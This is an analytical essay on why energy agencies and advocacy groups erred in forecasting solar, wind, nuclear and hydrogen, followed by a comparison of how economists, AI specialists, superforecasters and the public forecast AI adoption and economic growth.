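In the 2000s Germany guaranteed a high fixed price to anyone who sold solar power to the grid. Nemet (2019) calls this "Germany's gift to the world" and puts it at $220 billion. German demand helped manufacturers expand and improve, which made panels cheaper for buyers everywhere. Chinese firms scaled up production to serve the German market, and China later became the largest market.

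This sets up a feedback loop. Subsidies raise sales, higher sales lower costs, and lower costs raise sales in countries that never paid a subsidy. Carbon Brief's *Why the low carbon transition may be much cheaper than models predict* argues that models without such feedback underuse the key technologies and overestimate costs. Creutzig adds that energy models usually represented climate policy as a single carbon price across the economy. A carbon price favours whatever is cheapest now, while Germany's policy supported solar panels when they were among the most expensive options. The models also assumed that people minimise costs, although many households paid extra to have panels on their own roofs.

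The EIA did model learning, and its *Issues in Midterm Analysis and Forecasting 1999* includes a paper on it. But projected costs depend on whose production the model counts. Suppose a country doubles its solar capacity while the world's capacity grows eightfold. If each doubling cuts costs by 20 percent, a model that counts only domestic panels projects a 20 percent fall, while costs in the real market fall by 49 percent. RMI accuses the EIA of missing this global market, including the fast growth in China, India and Mexico.

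Baumgärtner and Farmer found some direct evidence that learning crosses borders, even for costs one might expect to depend mostly on local experience. They studied the costs of a solar farm apart from its panels, including inverters, mounting, labour and permits. In a statistical model that included both national and global capacity, these costs fell by about 11 percent with each doubling of the country's own capacity and by about 12 percent with each doubling of the world's. National costs also moved towards the world average over five to seven years. For wind farms, they found no clear effect of either national or global capacity.

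These are correlations, and costs may have fallen for reasons unrelated to deployment. German subsidies would have made panels cheaper under Wright's law but not under Moore's law, and the two laws are hard to tell apart while production grows exponentially. The best evidence for cause and effect comes from the Second World War, when governments ordered huge quantities of equipment for military reasons. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of that period which found that higher demand lowered prices, though a simple time trend predicted prices about as well.

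They also calculate that China was responsible for only 0.05 percent of the total fall in the cost of solar energy. They get this figure by dividing about five, the factor they attribute to China, by 10,000, the factor by which solar electricity has become cheaper since 1957. A logarithmic scale suits a cost that falls by a percentage each year, and on that scale a factor of five is about 17 percent of the total fall and 70 percent of the tenfold fall since 2006. China therefore accounted for a large share of the fall in the years when the IEA's projections were furthest off.

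The IEA knew about the feedback and described China's growth as a "virtuous cycle" of policy support and falling costs. China's 2020 target for solar power rose from 1.8 GW in 2008 to 105 GW by the end of 2016, when officials were discussing 210 GW or more. A projection that holds policy at its latest level leaves out the part of the cycle in which cheaper panels lead governments to raise their targets.

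The policy assumption is hard to separate from the other causes. Governments adopted stronger policies than the IEA had assumed partly because panels were cheaper than it had assumed. Rerunning an old model with the new policies would attribute the whole difference to the policy assumption, even though cheaper panels caused part of it.

The feedback does not make every projection too low, because it depends on governments being willing to respond. The IEA noted that China had accounted for 75 percent of the growth in solar deployment over the five years to 2017, so a change in Chinese policy could slow the whole market, as the 2025 pricing reform did.

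### How much each explanation can carry

The evidence is strongest that the models assumed costs would fall too slowly, because researchers have compared thousands of projections with actual costs. Out-of-date starting costs are also well documented for climate models, and in at least one case for the EIA's inputs. Neither error can explain the IEA's flat projections unless the IEA also misjudged how buyers respond to price. Greenpeace came close on the amount of solar power even though its cost estimates were far too high.

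Limits on growth held back wind in the EIA's model under a strong climate policy, but had little effect on the reference case. Their role in the IEA's model is only suspected. The feedback between countries is very plausible, and there is some evidence for each step, but nobody has measured how much of the agencies' error it caused.

*The underestimated potential of solar energy to mitigate climate change* (2017), by Creutzig and colleagues, comes closest to testing several mechanisms together. An earlier comparison of models for the IPCC had projected that solar power would supply about 5 to 17 percent of the world's electricity in 2050 if governments limited warming to 2°C. Creutzig and colleagues reran one climate model with the actual growth and cost of solar power and a revised treatment of learning. Solar's share in 2050 rose to 30 percent with a high floor cost and as much as 50 percent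 with a low one. Because they changed several inputs at once, we can't tell from the rerun which one mattered most. The outcome for 2050 is also unknown, but solar's share in 2025 was already within the earlier range for 2050.

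## What decided the direction of the error?

The IEA underestimated solar panels and overestimated ocean energy. Greenpeace came close on solar panels but was far too high on renewables' share of all energy. The direction of such errors could have depended on the forecaster's community, the policy assumed, the quantity predicted or the period in which the forecast appeared. Each of the four can explain why agencies' solar power forecasts were too low in the 2010s, so distinguishing between them requires cases where they imply different errors.

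| If the direction depends mainly on | we should see |
|---|---|
| the forecaster's community | one body erring on the same side for every technology and in every decade |
| the policy assumed | forecasts that are too low where governments add support and too high where they withdraw it |
| the quantity predicted | rival forecasters erring on the same side about the same thing |
| the period | everyone who wrote in the same years erring on the same side |

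### Twenty-five studies of American renewables

In the late 1990s critics complained that renewable energy had received nearly thirty years of public support and had not delivered what its proponents promised. McVeigh, Burtraw and colleagues (1999) tested this complaint in *Winner, Loser, or Innocent Victim?*, a discussion paper from Resources for the Future. They found about 60 studies with projections for American wind, solar, geothermal and biomass power, and examined 25 in detail. They weighted each study by its rigour, converted costs to 1995 dollars, and compared the median projection from each decade with what happened.

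Costs mostly fell at least as far as the studies had projected. Early projections for solar panels were the main exception. One put the cost of solar electricity at about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour by 1990, but it still cost more than 20 cents at the end of that decade.

In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences committee projected up to 45 GW of American wind power in 1995. At a typical 25 percent of full output, 45 GW would generate about 99 TWh a year, but wind farms generated only 3.2 TWh in 1995, a signed error of −3.4. The committee also projected 150 TWh from solar panels in 2000, but the panels in place in 1995 could produce only about 0.1 TWh. Biomass exceeded its projections, and wind roughly matched the much lower projections from the 1980s.

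McVeigh and colleagues attribute the shortfall to falling prices for conventional power. An EIA forecast starting from 1983 put the 1995 cost of generating electricity at 6.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, but the actual cost was 3.6 cents, an error of −0.58. Fuel accounted for nearly all of the difference, costing 1.1 cents instead of 4. Oil had become cheap, and the government had deregulated natural gas and the railways that carry coal. A wind farm could therefore meet its cost target and still lose to a coal plant that had become cheaper than forecast.

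The same studies were therefore right about one quantity and wrong about another. The cost of a wind turbine depends largely on its manufacturers, while wind output also depends on the prices of competing energy sources. This supports the quantity explanation, but output forecasts are not always too high. In the 2010s, solar panel costs fell faster than forecast and solar output beat most forecasts.

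McVeigh and colleagues also sorted the studies by who had produced them. Campaign groups made the lowest output projections for wind, geothermal and biomass, and these were below the actual output. The researchers had expected these groups to be the most optimistic, since they had promoted renewables. Government bodies and research organisations tended to project the most output, and their projections were too high for nearly everything except biomass. The groups' cost projections hardly differed.

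This contradicts the usual story about cautious agencies and hopeful advocates, but the evidence is thin. Only four of the 25 studies came from campaign groups or independent advocates, including a book by Lovins, while 15 came from government bodies. The researchers could not find original forecasts from the renewables industry, which might well have been more optimistic. They also describe the utilities' own Electric Power Research Institute as usually the most cautious of all, which is hard to reconcile with the finding about campaign groups.

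Some of the difference between the groups probably also comes from when the studies were written. Six of the fifteen government studies date from the 1970s, and all three from research organisations date from about 1979 to 1981, when people expected oil to stay expensive. Two of the four campaign studies date from the 1990s, when everyone had lowered their projections.

The review cannot isolate the effect of policy because most of the studies did not state their assumptions. The researchers acknowledged in Resources, RFF's magazine, that some projections had counted on high levels of government support. But federal spending on renewable energy research fell from more than $1.3 billion in 1980 to $129 million in 1990. Solar thermal power suffered especially, and Luz International, which had built nine such plants in California, went bankrupt. A forecaster in 1979 who assumed lasting support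 would have overestimated renewable energy because Congress withdrew it. The EIA later made the opposite error, underestimating wind because Congress kept renewing a tax credit.

The Renewable Energy Policy Project, which favoured renewables, commissioned the review. Robert Bradley, an opponent of renewable subsidies who then worked at the energy company Enron, wrote a letter to Burtraw contrasting real victories with moral ones, which he quotes on MasterResource, a free-market blog. He had a point, since meeting a cost target does not supply any electricity. But his objection is about whether the subsidies were worthwhile, and it does not affect the comparison of forecasts with outcomes.

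### One agency over forty years

The EIA has forecast the 2020 share of renewables in American electricity since 1979. ASME collected five of these forecasts, with and without hydropower.

| Year of forecast | Renewable share in 2020 | Signed error | Share without hydropower | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 14.4% | +0.31 | 8.8% | +0.33 |
| 2001 | 8.1% | +0.89 | 2.8% | +1.47 |
| 2005 | 8.5% | +0.84 | 2.3% | +1.67 |
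| 2010 | 15.1% | +0.27 | 8.0% | +0.42 |
| 2015 | 15.6% | +0.23 | 8.3% | +0.39 |
| Outcome | 19.7% | | 12.2% | |

Caution at the agency could explain why all five forecasts were too low, but it cannot explain why the forecast almost halved between 1979 and 2001 and then almost doubled by 2010. The 1979 forecast was nearly as accurate as the 2010 one, although it was made four times as far ahead.

Fuel prices can explain the fall, since the EIA wrote its 1979 forecast during an oil crisis and its 2001 forecast after two decades of cheaper fossil fuel. The policy explanation fits the rise from 2005 to 2010, which followed new support for renewables, including the 2009 stimulus. The effects of policy and period are difficult to separate, because governments tend to support renewables when fuel is expensive and lose interest when it is cheap.

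The EIA did not become more accurate as 2020 approached, after adjusting for the shorter forecast period. Excluding hydropower, the error was 0.08 per year ahead in both the 2001 and 2015 forecasts.

Opponents of subsidies used the same low figures. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that Americans could expect only 2.8 percent of their electricity from solar, wind, geothermal and biomass in 2020. That is exactly the EIA's 2001 figure, and Cato presumably took it from there, so the two count as a single forecast.

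Wind power is the clearest case of official forecasters erring in both directions. The National Academy committee's forecast for 1995 was about 31 times too high. Brian Roach, an economist at Boston University, compared the EIA's projections from 2000 with the outcome in 2020. According to Yuen, in *Signs of Hope?*, actual wind capacity was 16 times the reference case, an error of +2.8. Even the EIA's "high renewables" case was too low by a factor of four. Both bodies were forecasting for the same country, 16 to 20 years ahead.

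### Nuclear power, carbon capture and hydrogen

Sven Teske, who led the work on the Greenpeace scenarios, reviewed two decades of the IEA's World Energy Outlooks for the University of Technology Sydney. He found that the agency had overestimated fossil fuels, nuclear power and carbon capture and storage (burying carbon dioxide trapped at power stations and factories), while underestimating renewables. The agency left out offshore wind until it was already supplying significant amounts of electricity. Teske concluded that the IEA leans towards scenarios that disrupt the fossil fuel industry as little as possible.

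He told Energy Monitor, a news site, that solar and wind capacity had almost tripled between 2010 and 2020 while nobody had built a commercially viable carbon capture project. Hans-Josef Fell, a former Green member of the German parliament, told the site that the agency's bias came from its roots in the oil industry and the interests of some member countries.

A wish to protect fossil fuels would not explain why the IEA also overestimated ocean energy and three other renewable technologies. If that wish had caused the errors, an oil company should have done worse than the agencies, but Yuen notes that BP's forecasts have generally been more accurate than the EIA's or the IEA's. The IEA answers, in a Q&A about its *World Energy Outlook 2020* (2020), that solar and wind grew faster than many projections of the period, including its own. Teske also produces scenarios that compete with the IEA's.

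His finding on nuclear power does not hold for every edition. The agency's 2000 Outlook projected 323 GW of nuclear capacity in 2020, according to *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power*, a review by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. Capacity was 371.5 GW at the end of 2023, according to Power Technology, so the projection was somewhat too low.

The overestimates of nuclear power are older. In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy, predicted that capacity would reach 4,500 GW. In 1998, 343 GW was running, according to edie's *Nuclear power no longer competitive*. American officials once expected the United States to have 1,200 GW by 2000, but it had 98 GW, an error of −2.5. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences attributes that forecast to the EIA, though it may come from a predecessor,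 since Congress created the EIA in 1977.

The next table shows world nuclear forecasts over time. The IAEA made its forecast for 1980 in the mid-1970s and its forecast for 2000 around 1980. The EIA's figure comes from Nuclear Engineering International's *The future is changing*. The outcome for 1980 is calculated back from the growth rates that edie reports.

| Forecaster and date | Target year | Forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
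|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, mid-1970s | 1980 | 250 GW | about 136 GW | −0.6 |
| IAEA, about 1980 | 2000 | 1,030–1,650 GW | 343 GW (1998) | −1.1 to −1.6 |
| IEA, 2000 | 2020 | 323 GW | 371.5 GW (2023) | +0.1 |
| EIA, 2002 | 2020 | 359 GW | 371.5 GW (2023) | +0.03 |

The IAEA had an obvious reason to be hopeful, so the early errors fit the community explanation, but they fit the period explanation equally well. Forecasters of the time, whatever their employer, tended to assume that the rapid growth in electricity demand of the 1960s would continue. McVeigh and colleagues note that American utilities committed to too many new plants as a result, both nuclear and fossil.

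By the 1990s, forecasters had become pessimistic about nuclear power. The Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group, expected nuclear capacity to begin a lasting decline by 2002 at the latest. Early editions of the EIA's international outlook also predicted falling nuclear output, and the agency raised its forecast in 2002 partly because American owners were extending their reactors' licences. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the EIA reviewed its forecasts for 2000 and found that they had mostly been too high for oil, gas, hydropower and other renewables, but not for nuclear power. The EIA and Worldwatch had little else in common, but both were too pessimistic about nuclear power in the same years.

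This conflicts with a recent study whose abstract appears in *Nuclear* (2026), a post by the anti-nuclear campaign group Salisbury CND. According to the abstract, the IAEA, the IEA and the climate models have kept projecting strong nuclear growth since the 1970s. That may be true of many projections, but not of the IEA's in 2000. The next reversal may already be under way. The IEA now expects 663 GW of nuclear power in 2040 if governments carry out their stated policies, and the World Nuclear Association expects about 12 percent more.

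Carbon capture projections are harder to judge because many came from normative scenarios, which may include a lot of carbon capture only because the model cannot reach its climate target without it.

Green hydrogen, made by splitting water with renewable electricity, allows a cleaner test. In *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, Odenweller and Ueckerdt tracked 190 projects that developers had announced for 2023. In 2021 these announcements totalled 4.3 GW of electrolysers, the machines that split the water. Developers finished 0.3 GW on time, or 7 percent, a signed error of −2.7 in about two years. The on-time rate for 2022 was 6 percent. Even projects with a final investment decision mostly ran late or disappeared.

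Odenweller and Ueckerdt suggest that the pandemic, high electricity prices and rising interest rates may have contributed to the hydrogen shortfall. But solar developers faced the same interest rates in those years, and the IEA's forecasts for solar were far too low, so the period cannot explain errors in opposite directions. Policy assumptions do not easily explain the shortfall either. More than 40 governments had adopted hydrogen strategies, although many were slow to provide actual support.

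Who made the forecast matters more here. These figures came from companies that wanted investors and subsidies, and announcing a project costs little. An announcement is also not quite a forecast, because the company may only be exploring an idea. The IEA compiles the announcements and warns that not all the projects will go ahead. Its count of low-emissions hydrogen announced for 2030, which includes hydrogen made from fossil fuels with carbon capture, fell from 49 million tonnes to 37 million in 2025, according to Reuters' *IEA cuts 2030 low-emissions hydrogen production outlook by nearly a quarter*. The IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review 2026* (2026) lowered the count again to 27 million, and developers have firmly committed to only 4.3 million.

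### Small units and large projects

Solar panels beat their forecasts, while nuclear reactors, carbon capture and hydrogen plants fell short. Size may be one reason, since factories make solar panels by the million but reactors are built one at a time. *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compared energy technologies on a scale from "granular" (small, cheap and easily repeated) to "lumpy" (large, expensive and indivisible).

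Technologies that come in smaller units spread faster and became cheaper faster. Each new unit gives manufacturers another chance to learn, and a buyer who makes a mistake loses little. Larger hydroelectric, nuclear and thermal plants tended to have worse cost overruns, but larger solar and wind farms did not, because a large solar farm repeats the same panel many times.

These relationships are loose. The cost of a single unit accounts for only 22 percent of the variation in how long technologies took to go from 1 to 50 percent of their market. Unit size accounts for 33 percent of the variation in learning rates. Cars are fairly granular but spread slowly because they needed new roads and changed how people lived.

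Construction budgets are more direct evidence about forecasts, because a budget is a forecast of cost. Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu of Boston University studied 662 energy projects in 83 countries. Nuclear plants cost on average 102.5 percent more than planned, a signed error of about +0.7, according to the trade magazine POWER. Solar farms and transmission lines often came in early or under budget, Boston University reports. Hydrogen and carbon capture were among the worst for both cost and delay, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Investment risk highest for nuclear power, lowest for solar* (2025). Bent Flyvbjerg, who researches large projects, told Inside Climate News that solar power overran least of all project types in his own database (*What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*). But fossil fuel plants also came close to budget, even though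 they are large.

None of these researchers tested whether unit size predicts errors in deployment forecasts. The older cases suggest it doesn't do so reliably. Solar panels were as granular in 1979 as they are now, yet forecasts made then were far too high. Biomass plants are large, yet they beat their projections in the 1990s. Reactors did slightly better than the IEA expected in 2000.

The argument also has a gap, because unit size explains the direction of a forecast error only while forecasters ignore how size affects the outcome. A forecaster who knows that reactors run late can forecast fewer reactors.

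A technology is also easy to classify after seeing how it did. Manufacturers can mass-produce the core of an electrolyser, so an optimist in 2021 could have called green hydrogen the next solar power. Odenweller and Ueckerdt point out that the rest of the plant is complex and needs custom work. If the projects had succeeded, someone would probably be citing hydrogen as proof that small units succeed.

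### What forecasters gain from missing

Economists have studied why professional forecasters might publish numbers they don't quite believe. In Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, forecasters all have the same information but serve different clients. Some clients watch a forecaster's accuracy closely. Others only notice whoever was right last time. The model in the earlier working paper gives each forecaster an expected wage of

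w − s(μ − x)² + bP f(x)/n(x),

where x is the published forecast and μ is the average outcome that everyone privately expects. The second term is the penalty for inaccuracy, and s is its weight. In the last term, P is the value of the publicity for being right, b is how much of it reaches the forecaster, f(x) is the probability of outcome x, and n(x) is the number of forecasters who published x and would have to share the publicity.

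Everyone publishes μ if only accuracy counts (b is zero), but forecasters spread out if only publicity counts (s is zero). Suppose the economy has a 60 percent chance of growing by 2 percent next year, and a 20 percent chance each of growing by 1 or 3 percent. Of 100 forecasters, 60 will publish 2 percent, 20 will publish 1 percent and 20 will publish 3 percent. Anyone who moves from one of the smaller groups to the biggest is more likely to win but shares the prize with more people, so they gain nothing by moving. As a result, 40 forecasters publish a number they consider unlikely.

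Laster and colleagues tested this on 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth from 1976 to 1995. Forecasts by independent forecasters, who depend most on publicity, were on average 0.82 percentage points from the consensus. Those by industrial corporations, which use forecasts for their own planning, were on average 0.37 points from it. A forecaster's type of employer explained about 10 percent of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus, but less than 1 percent of the variation in whether they were above or below it.

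The theory therefore explains why some forecasters make more extreme forecasts than others. It does not explain why a whole community would be too high or too low, because the model's average forecast is roughly unbiased. A 1990 study by Takatoshi Ito, which Laster and colleagues discuss, is a better precedent for the direction of the error. Ito found that exchange-rate forecasters leaned towards whatever would benefit their employers, and called this "wishful expectations". Laster and colleagues did not find this bias in their own data, but they caution that their groups did not divide neatly into firms that gain from growth and firms that don't.

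Energy industry groups often make higher forecasts for their own technology than the IEA does. The nuclear industry's association expects more nuclear power, and SolarPower Europe expects about a third more solar additions in 2030. The dates these forecasts cover have not arrived, so the gaps show a difference in optimism but not yet which forecasts are wrong.

Laster and colleagues also mention what they call the Rolodex hypothesis, after the card files in which journalists kept phone numbers. A forecaster can become the person journalists call for an extreme view, and keep getting calls without ever being right. This seems more likely with forecasts of energy in 2050 than with forecasts of next year's economic growth, because most of the people who make the 2050 forecasts will have retired by the time anyone can check them. Applying this to energy is a guess, since the studies cover short-term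 economic forecasts.

Newer evidence on incentives is mixed. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, found that professional forecasters put too little weight on public information, and that this bias disappears in forecasts made without strategic incentives. But *Forecast Walk-Downs and Strategic Incentives for Bias* finds that Federal Reserve System forecasters, who have strong reasons to be accurate, also start with high growth forecasts and revise them steadily downwards. A long run of revisions in one direction, like the IEA's for solar, therefore does not prove a motive.

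Communities may also influence forecasts before any modelling starts. Göke and colleagues describe how agencies, campaign groups and companies commission research institutes or consultants to build scenarios. The client and the modellers agree on a storyline and turn it into assumptions about fuel prices and demand before anyone runs the model. These assumptions can matter more than the model. In the 1980s, Bill Keepin and Brian Wynne showed that simple calculations with a few key assumptions could largely reproduce the results of an elaborate global energy model.

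Readers also filter forecasts by their source. Göke and colleagues cite interviews with researchers who avoided a scenario from an environmental group because citing it would not "look serious", although they did not doubt its quality. An official forecast can therefore reach more people than a better one from a campaigner. Their review describes how people make and use scenarios, but does not measure whether some groups' participation made the forecasts less accurate.

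### How much is shown

Nobody has tested the four explanations together on one set of forecasts. The measured results are the errors themselves, the difference between cost and output in the 1999 review, and the overruns on construction projects. The causes are mostly inferred from a small number of cases, many of them driven by a few large events. The fall in oil prices in the 1980s and the fall in solar costs each made hundreds of forecasts wrong at once.

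The cases are also a biased sample, because people write about forecasts that failed badly and rarely about ones that were slightly off, such as a geothermal projection that missed by a tenth. This makes all kinds of forecasters look worse than they are and probably exaggerates how consistently any one group erred.

Whether a forecast ended up too high or too low depended more on the technology and the decade than on the forecaster's community. Community did affect how high forecasts were, and Greenpeace's 2020 figures were above the IEA's for all six technologies. A forecaster could not have known the effect of the technology or the decade in advance, but the explanation by decade comes closest to one that a forecaster could use. Forecasters assumed that recent conditions would continue, which meant expensive fuel and growing demand in 1979, and cheap gas and stagnant nuclear power around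 2000. The direction of their error depended on what changed next.

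## Who forecasts AI adoption, and how far apart are they?

The IEA and Greenpeace mostly forecast different things for different purposes, so comparing their forecasts cannot show how much a forecast depends on who made it. AI allows a better test because, since 2025, several teams have put the same questions to economists, AI company staff, proven forecasters and the general public. Most of the answers concern 2030 or later, so they show how much these groups disagree but not yet how accurate their forecasts are.

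### The forecasters

The heads of AI companies make the most dramatic public forecasts. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites two of these forecasts. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that whole classes of jobs would disappear.

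Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also publishes scenarios. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) gives the size of the American economy in January 2030 under each scenario, starting from about $31 trillion in January 2026. The growth rates below follow from those figures.

| Anthropic's scenario | US economy in January 2030 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $33.56 trillion | 2.0% |
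| Modest | $34.10 trillion | 2.4% |
| Substantial | $36.34 trillion | 4.1% |
| Extreme | $44.44 trillion | 9.4% |

Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that some economists, including Ben Moll, doubt that growth will be as high as in the more dramatic scenarios. Some independent forecasters expect change at least as fast as those scenarios describe. The best-known example is AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people at it.

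Academic economists disagree widely. Daron Acemoglu calculated that realistic near-term AI adoption would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the gain at 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, 7 to 19 times as much.

Budget offices, central banks, investment banks and consultancies forecast the whole economy, with AI as one influence among many. Karger and colleagues collected nine such forecasts of American growth for 2025–2029. Eight of them, including those of the Congressional Budget Office, Goldman Sachs and Deloitte, are between 1.9 and 2.1 percent a year, about the same as in Anthropic's scenario without AI. The ninth, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, is 2.8 percent. The Congressional Budget Office, much like the EIA's reference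 case, assumes that current law stays in place, while the White House assumes that its own policies take effect. The gap between the two forecasts may therefore have little to do with AI.

Superforecasters come from different professions and earned the name through accuracy. Most did so by finishing a year in the top 2 percent of a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency.

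Some researchers expect AI to spread slowly even if it improves quickly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they told readers who had adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed them that they might have misunderstood it. The argument is about how people and organisations take up a technology, so a model's quality neither supports nor refutes it.

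In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects. In their example, AI may find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials take years. They do not treat that delay as fixed, and ask whether trials could become faster too. This group is difficult to place among the others, perhaps because a claim about what limits the pace is harder to score than a dated numerical forecast.

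### What counts as adoption

Forecasters can agree that AI is spreading and still mean very different quantities. All the figures in the next table describe the United States.

| Measure | Value | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 62% | May 2026 |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 45% | May 2026 |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 39.2% | Spring 2026 |
| Work hours in which AI assists | 6.3% | Spring 2026 |
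| Large firms with "deep" adoption | 5.7% | 2025 |
| Work hours that AI saves | 2.2% | Spring 2026 |

Most of these numbers come from a quarterly survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) gives the first two, and the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the spring 2026 figures. The figure for firms comes from *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), which counts a firm only if it uses AI to carry out business processes. Technology companies accounted for two-thirds of advanced adoption in 2025, and the study found no significant link between adoption and revenue per employee.

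The share of all work hours in which AI is used equals the share of workers who use it multiplied by the share of their hours in which they use it. If 39.2 percent of workers use AI and it assists 6.3 percent of all hours, those workers use it for about 16 percent of their hours, or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week.

More than a billion people worldwide use AI, but by the same arithmetic they could still be using it for only a small share of the world's working time. If 400 million of them use it for work as intensively as American users do, that equals 64 million people using AI for every hour they work, or less than 2 percent of a world workforce of about 3.5 billion. A company could therefore be right to announce a billion users while an economist is right to find almost no effect on output.

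Use within each job is also uneven. More than 80 percent of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but fewer than 3 percent of job tasks have at least half of workers using it. Medical secretaries use it far less than predicted from their tasks (16.8 percent against 61 percent). Bick and colleagues point to privacy rules and the consequences of errors in work of this kind, which supports the slow-diffusion view. Laundry workers, however, use AI about twice as much as predicted.

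People also tend to use AI for more tasks after six months of experience, so the share of hours assisted by AI may keep rising after the number of users levels off. By spring 2026, that share had risen from 4.1 to 6.3 percent in about a year and a half, but roughly three-quarters of the growth came from new users rather than heavier use.

Forecasts of AI spending may also cover different things. One panel of experts forecast private investment in AI, which totalled $130 billion worldwide in 2024 according to the data series they used. That series leaves out companies' spending on their own data centres. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that five American technology companies alone spent $448 billion on capital investments in 2025, though not all of it was for AI.

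Even counts of AI users differ by source. Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people in each country who use any of several AI tools, while Anthropic reports only the use of Claude. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) compares these data with a measure of how much of each country's work AI could do. That measure explains 77 percent of the variation between countries in Claude use and 61 percent in Microsoft's figures.

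### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a panel of AI experts in 2025 and plans to continue for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 339 experts, who include computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Respondents usually give a central estimate and a range, and explain their reasoning. Narayanan, who defends the slow-diffusion view, is one of the white paper's 23 authors.

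The median expert expected generative AI to assist 18 percent of American work hours in 2030, and the median member of the public expected 10 percent. That is a gap of 0.59 on the logarithmic scale used for signed errors, compared with 1.3 between the IEA's and Greenpeace's forecasts of solar generation in 2025. The median expert was 75 percent sure that generative AI would assist at least 9 percent of those hours.

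However, the survey told respondents that current use was 2 percent, a figure from an early version of Bick and colleagues' paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6 to 6.6 percent, with a midpoint of 4.1. Starting from 2 percent, an expert who expected use to grow ninefold and one who expected it to rise by 16 points would both have forecast 18 percent. Starting from 4.1 percent, they would have forecast 37 and 20 percent respectively. The range for current use is also wider than the gap between experts and the public, so whose forecast looks more accurate in 2030 could depend on how use is measured.

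Bettors on Manifold's play-money market *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* answered the same question. Their median was between 20 and 25 percent, and they gave about a one-in-five chance to a category that apparently covers everything above 50 percent. Few people had traded, so this is weak evidence of what bettors in general believe.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says experts expected AI to assist 80 percent of work hours by 2030, but they actually expected 18 percent. The report correctly gives the public's forecast as 10 percent. The error makes the experts' forecast look eight times as high as the public's, when it was less than twice as high.

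The institute asked experts what percentage of its panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most tasks. The average expert answered 23 percent, which the institute's white paper first reported as a 23 percent chance of that scenario. But an expert could be certain that progress would fall just short of "rapid" and still answer 20 percent, if they expected a fifth of the panel to choose it anyway. After readers pointed this out, the institute changed its wording to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to choose "rapid".

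In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the panel's first survey about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Respondents used a scale on which credit cards rank 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part in both surveys.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
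|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters' estimates moved towards the experts' and away from the public's. But 15 percent of participants raised their estimate by more than one level, and 11 percent lowered it by more than one. A single upward revision is also much weaker evidence of bias than the IEA's repeated revisions for solar power.

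When experts and superforecasters differ, the experts usually expect more progress. One exception was the question of when AI would reach 80 percent success on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster chose 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2037.

The panel also forecast the capacity of very large data centres in 2030. The median expert expected 92 GW, superforecasters 86 GW and the public 83 GW, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The IEA's projections range from 62 to 108 GW, a spread several times as wide as the gap between the groups.

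### What economists expect from AI

Karger and colleagues ran a longer survey between October 2025 and February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents first forecast how the American economy would develop, then forecast it again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. The survey took them eight hours on average.

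The next table shows each group's median forecast of annual economic growth. The last column gives the range that a typical member thought 80 percent likely to contain growth in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid AI | Typical range, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
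| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

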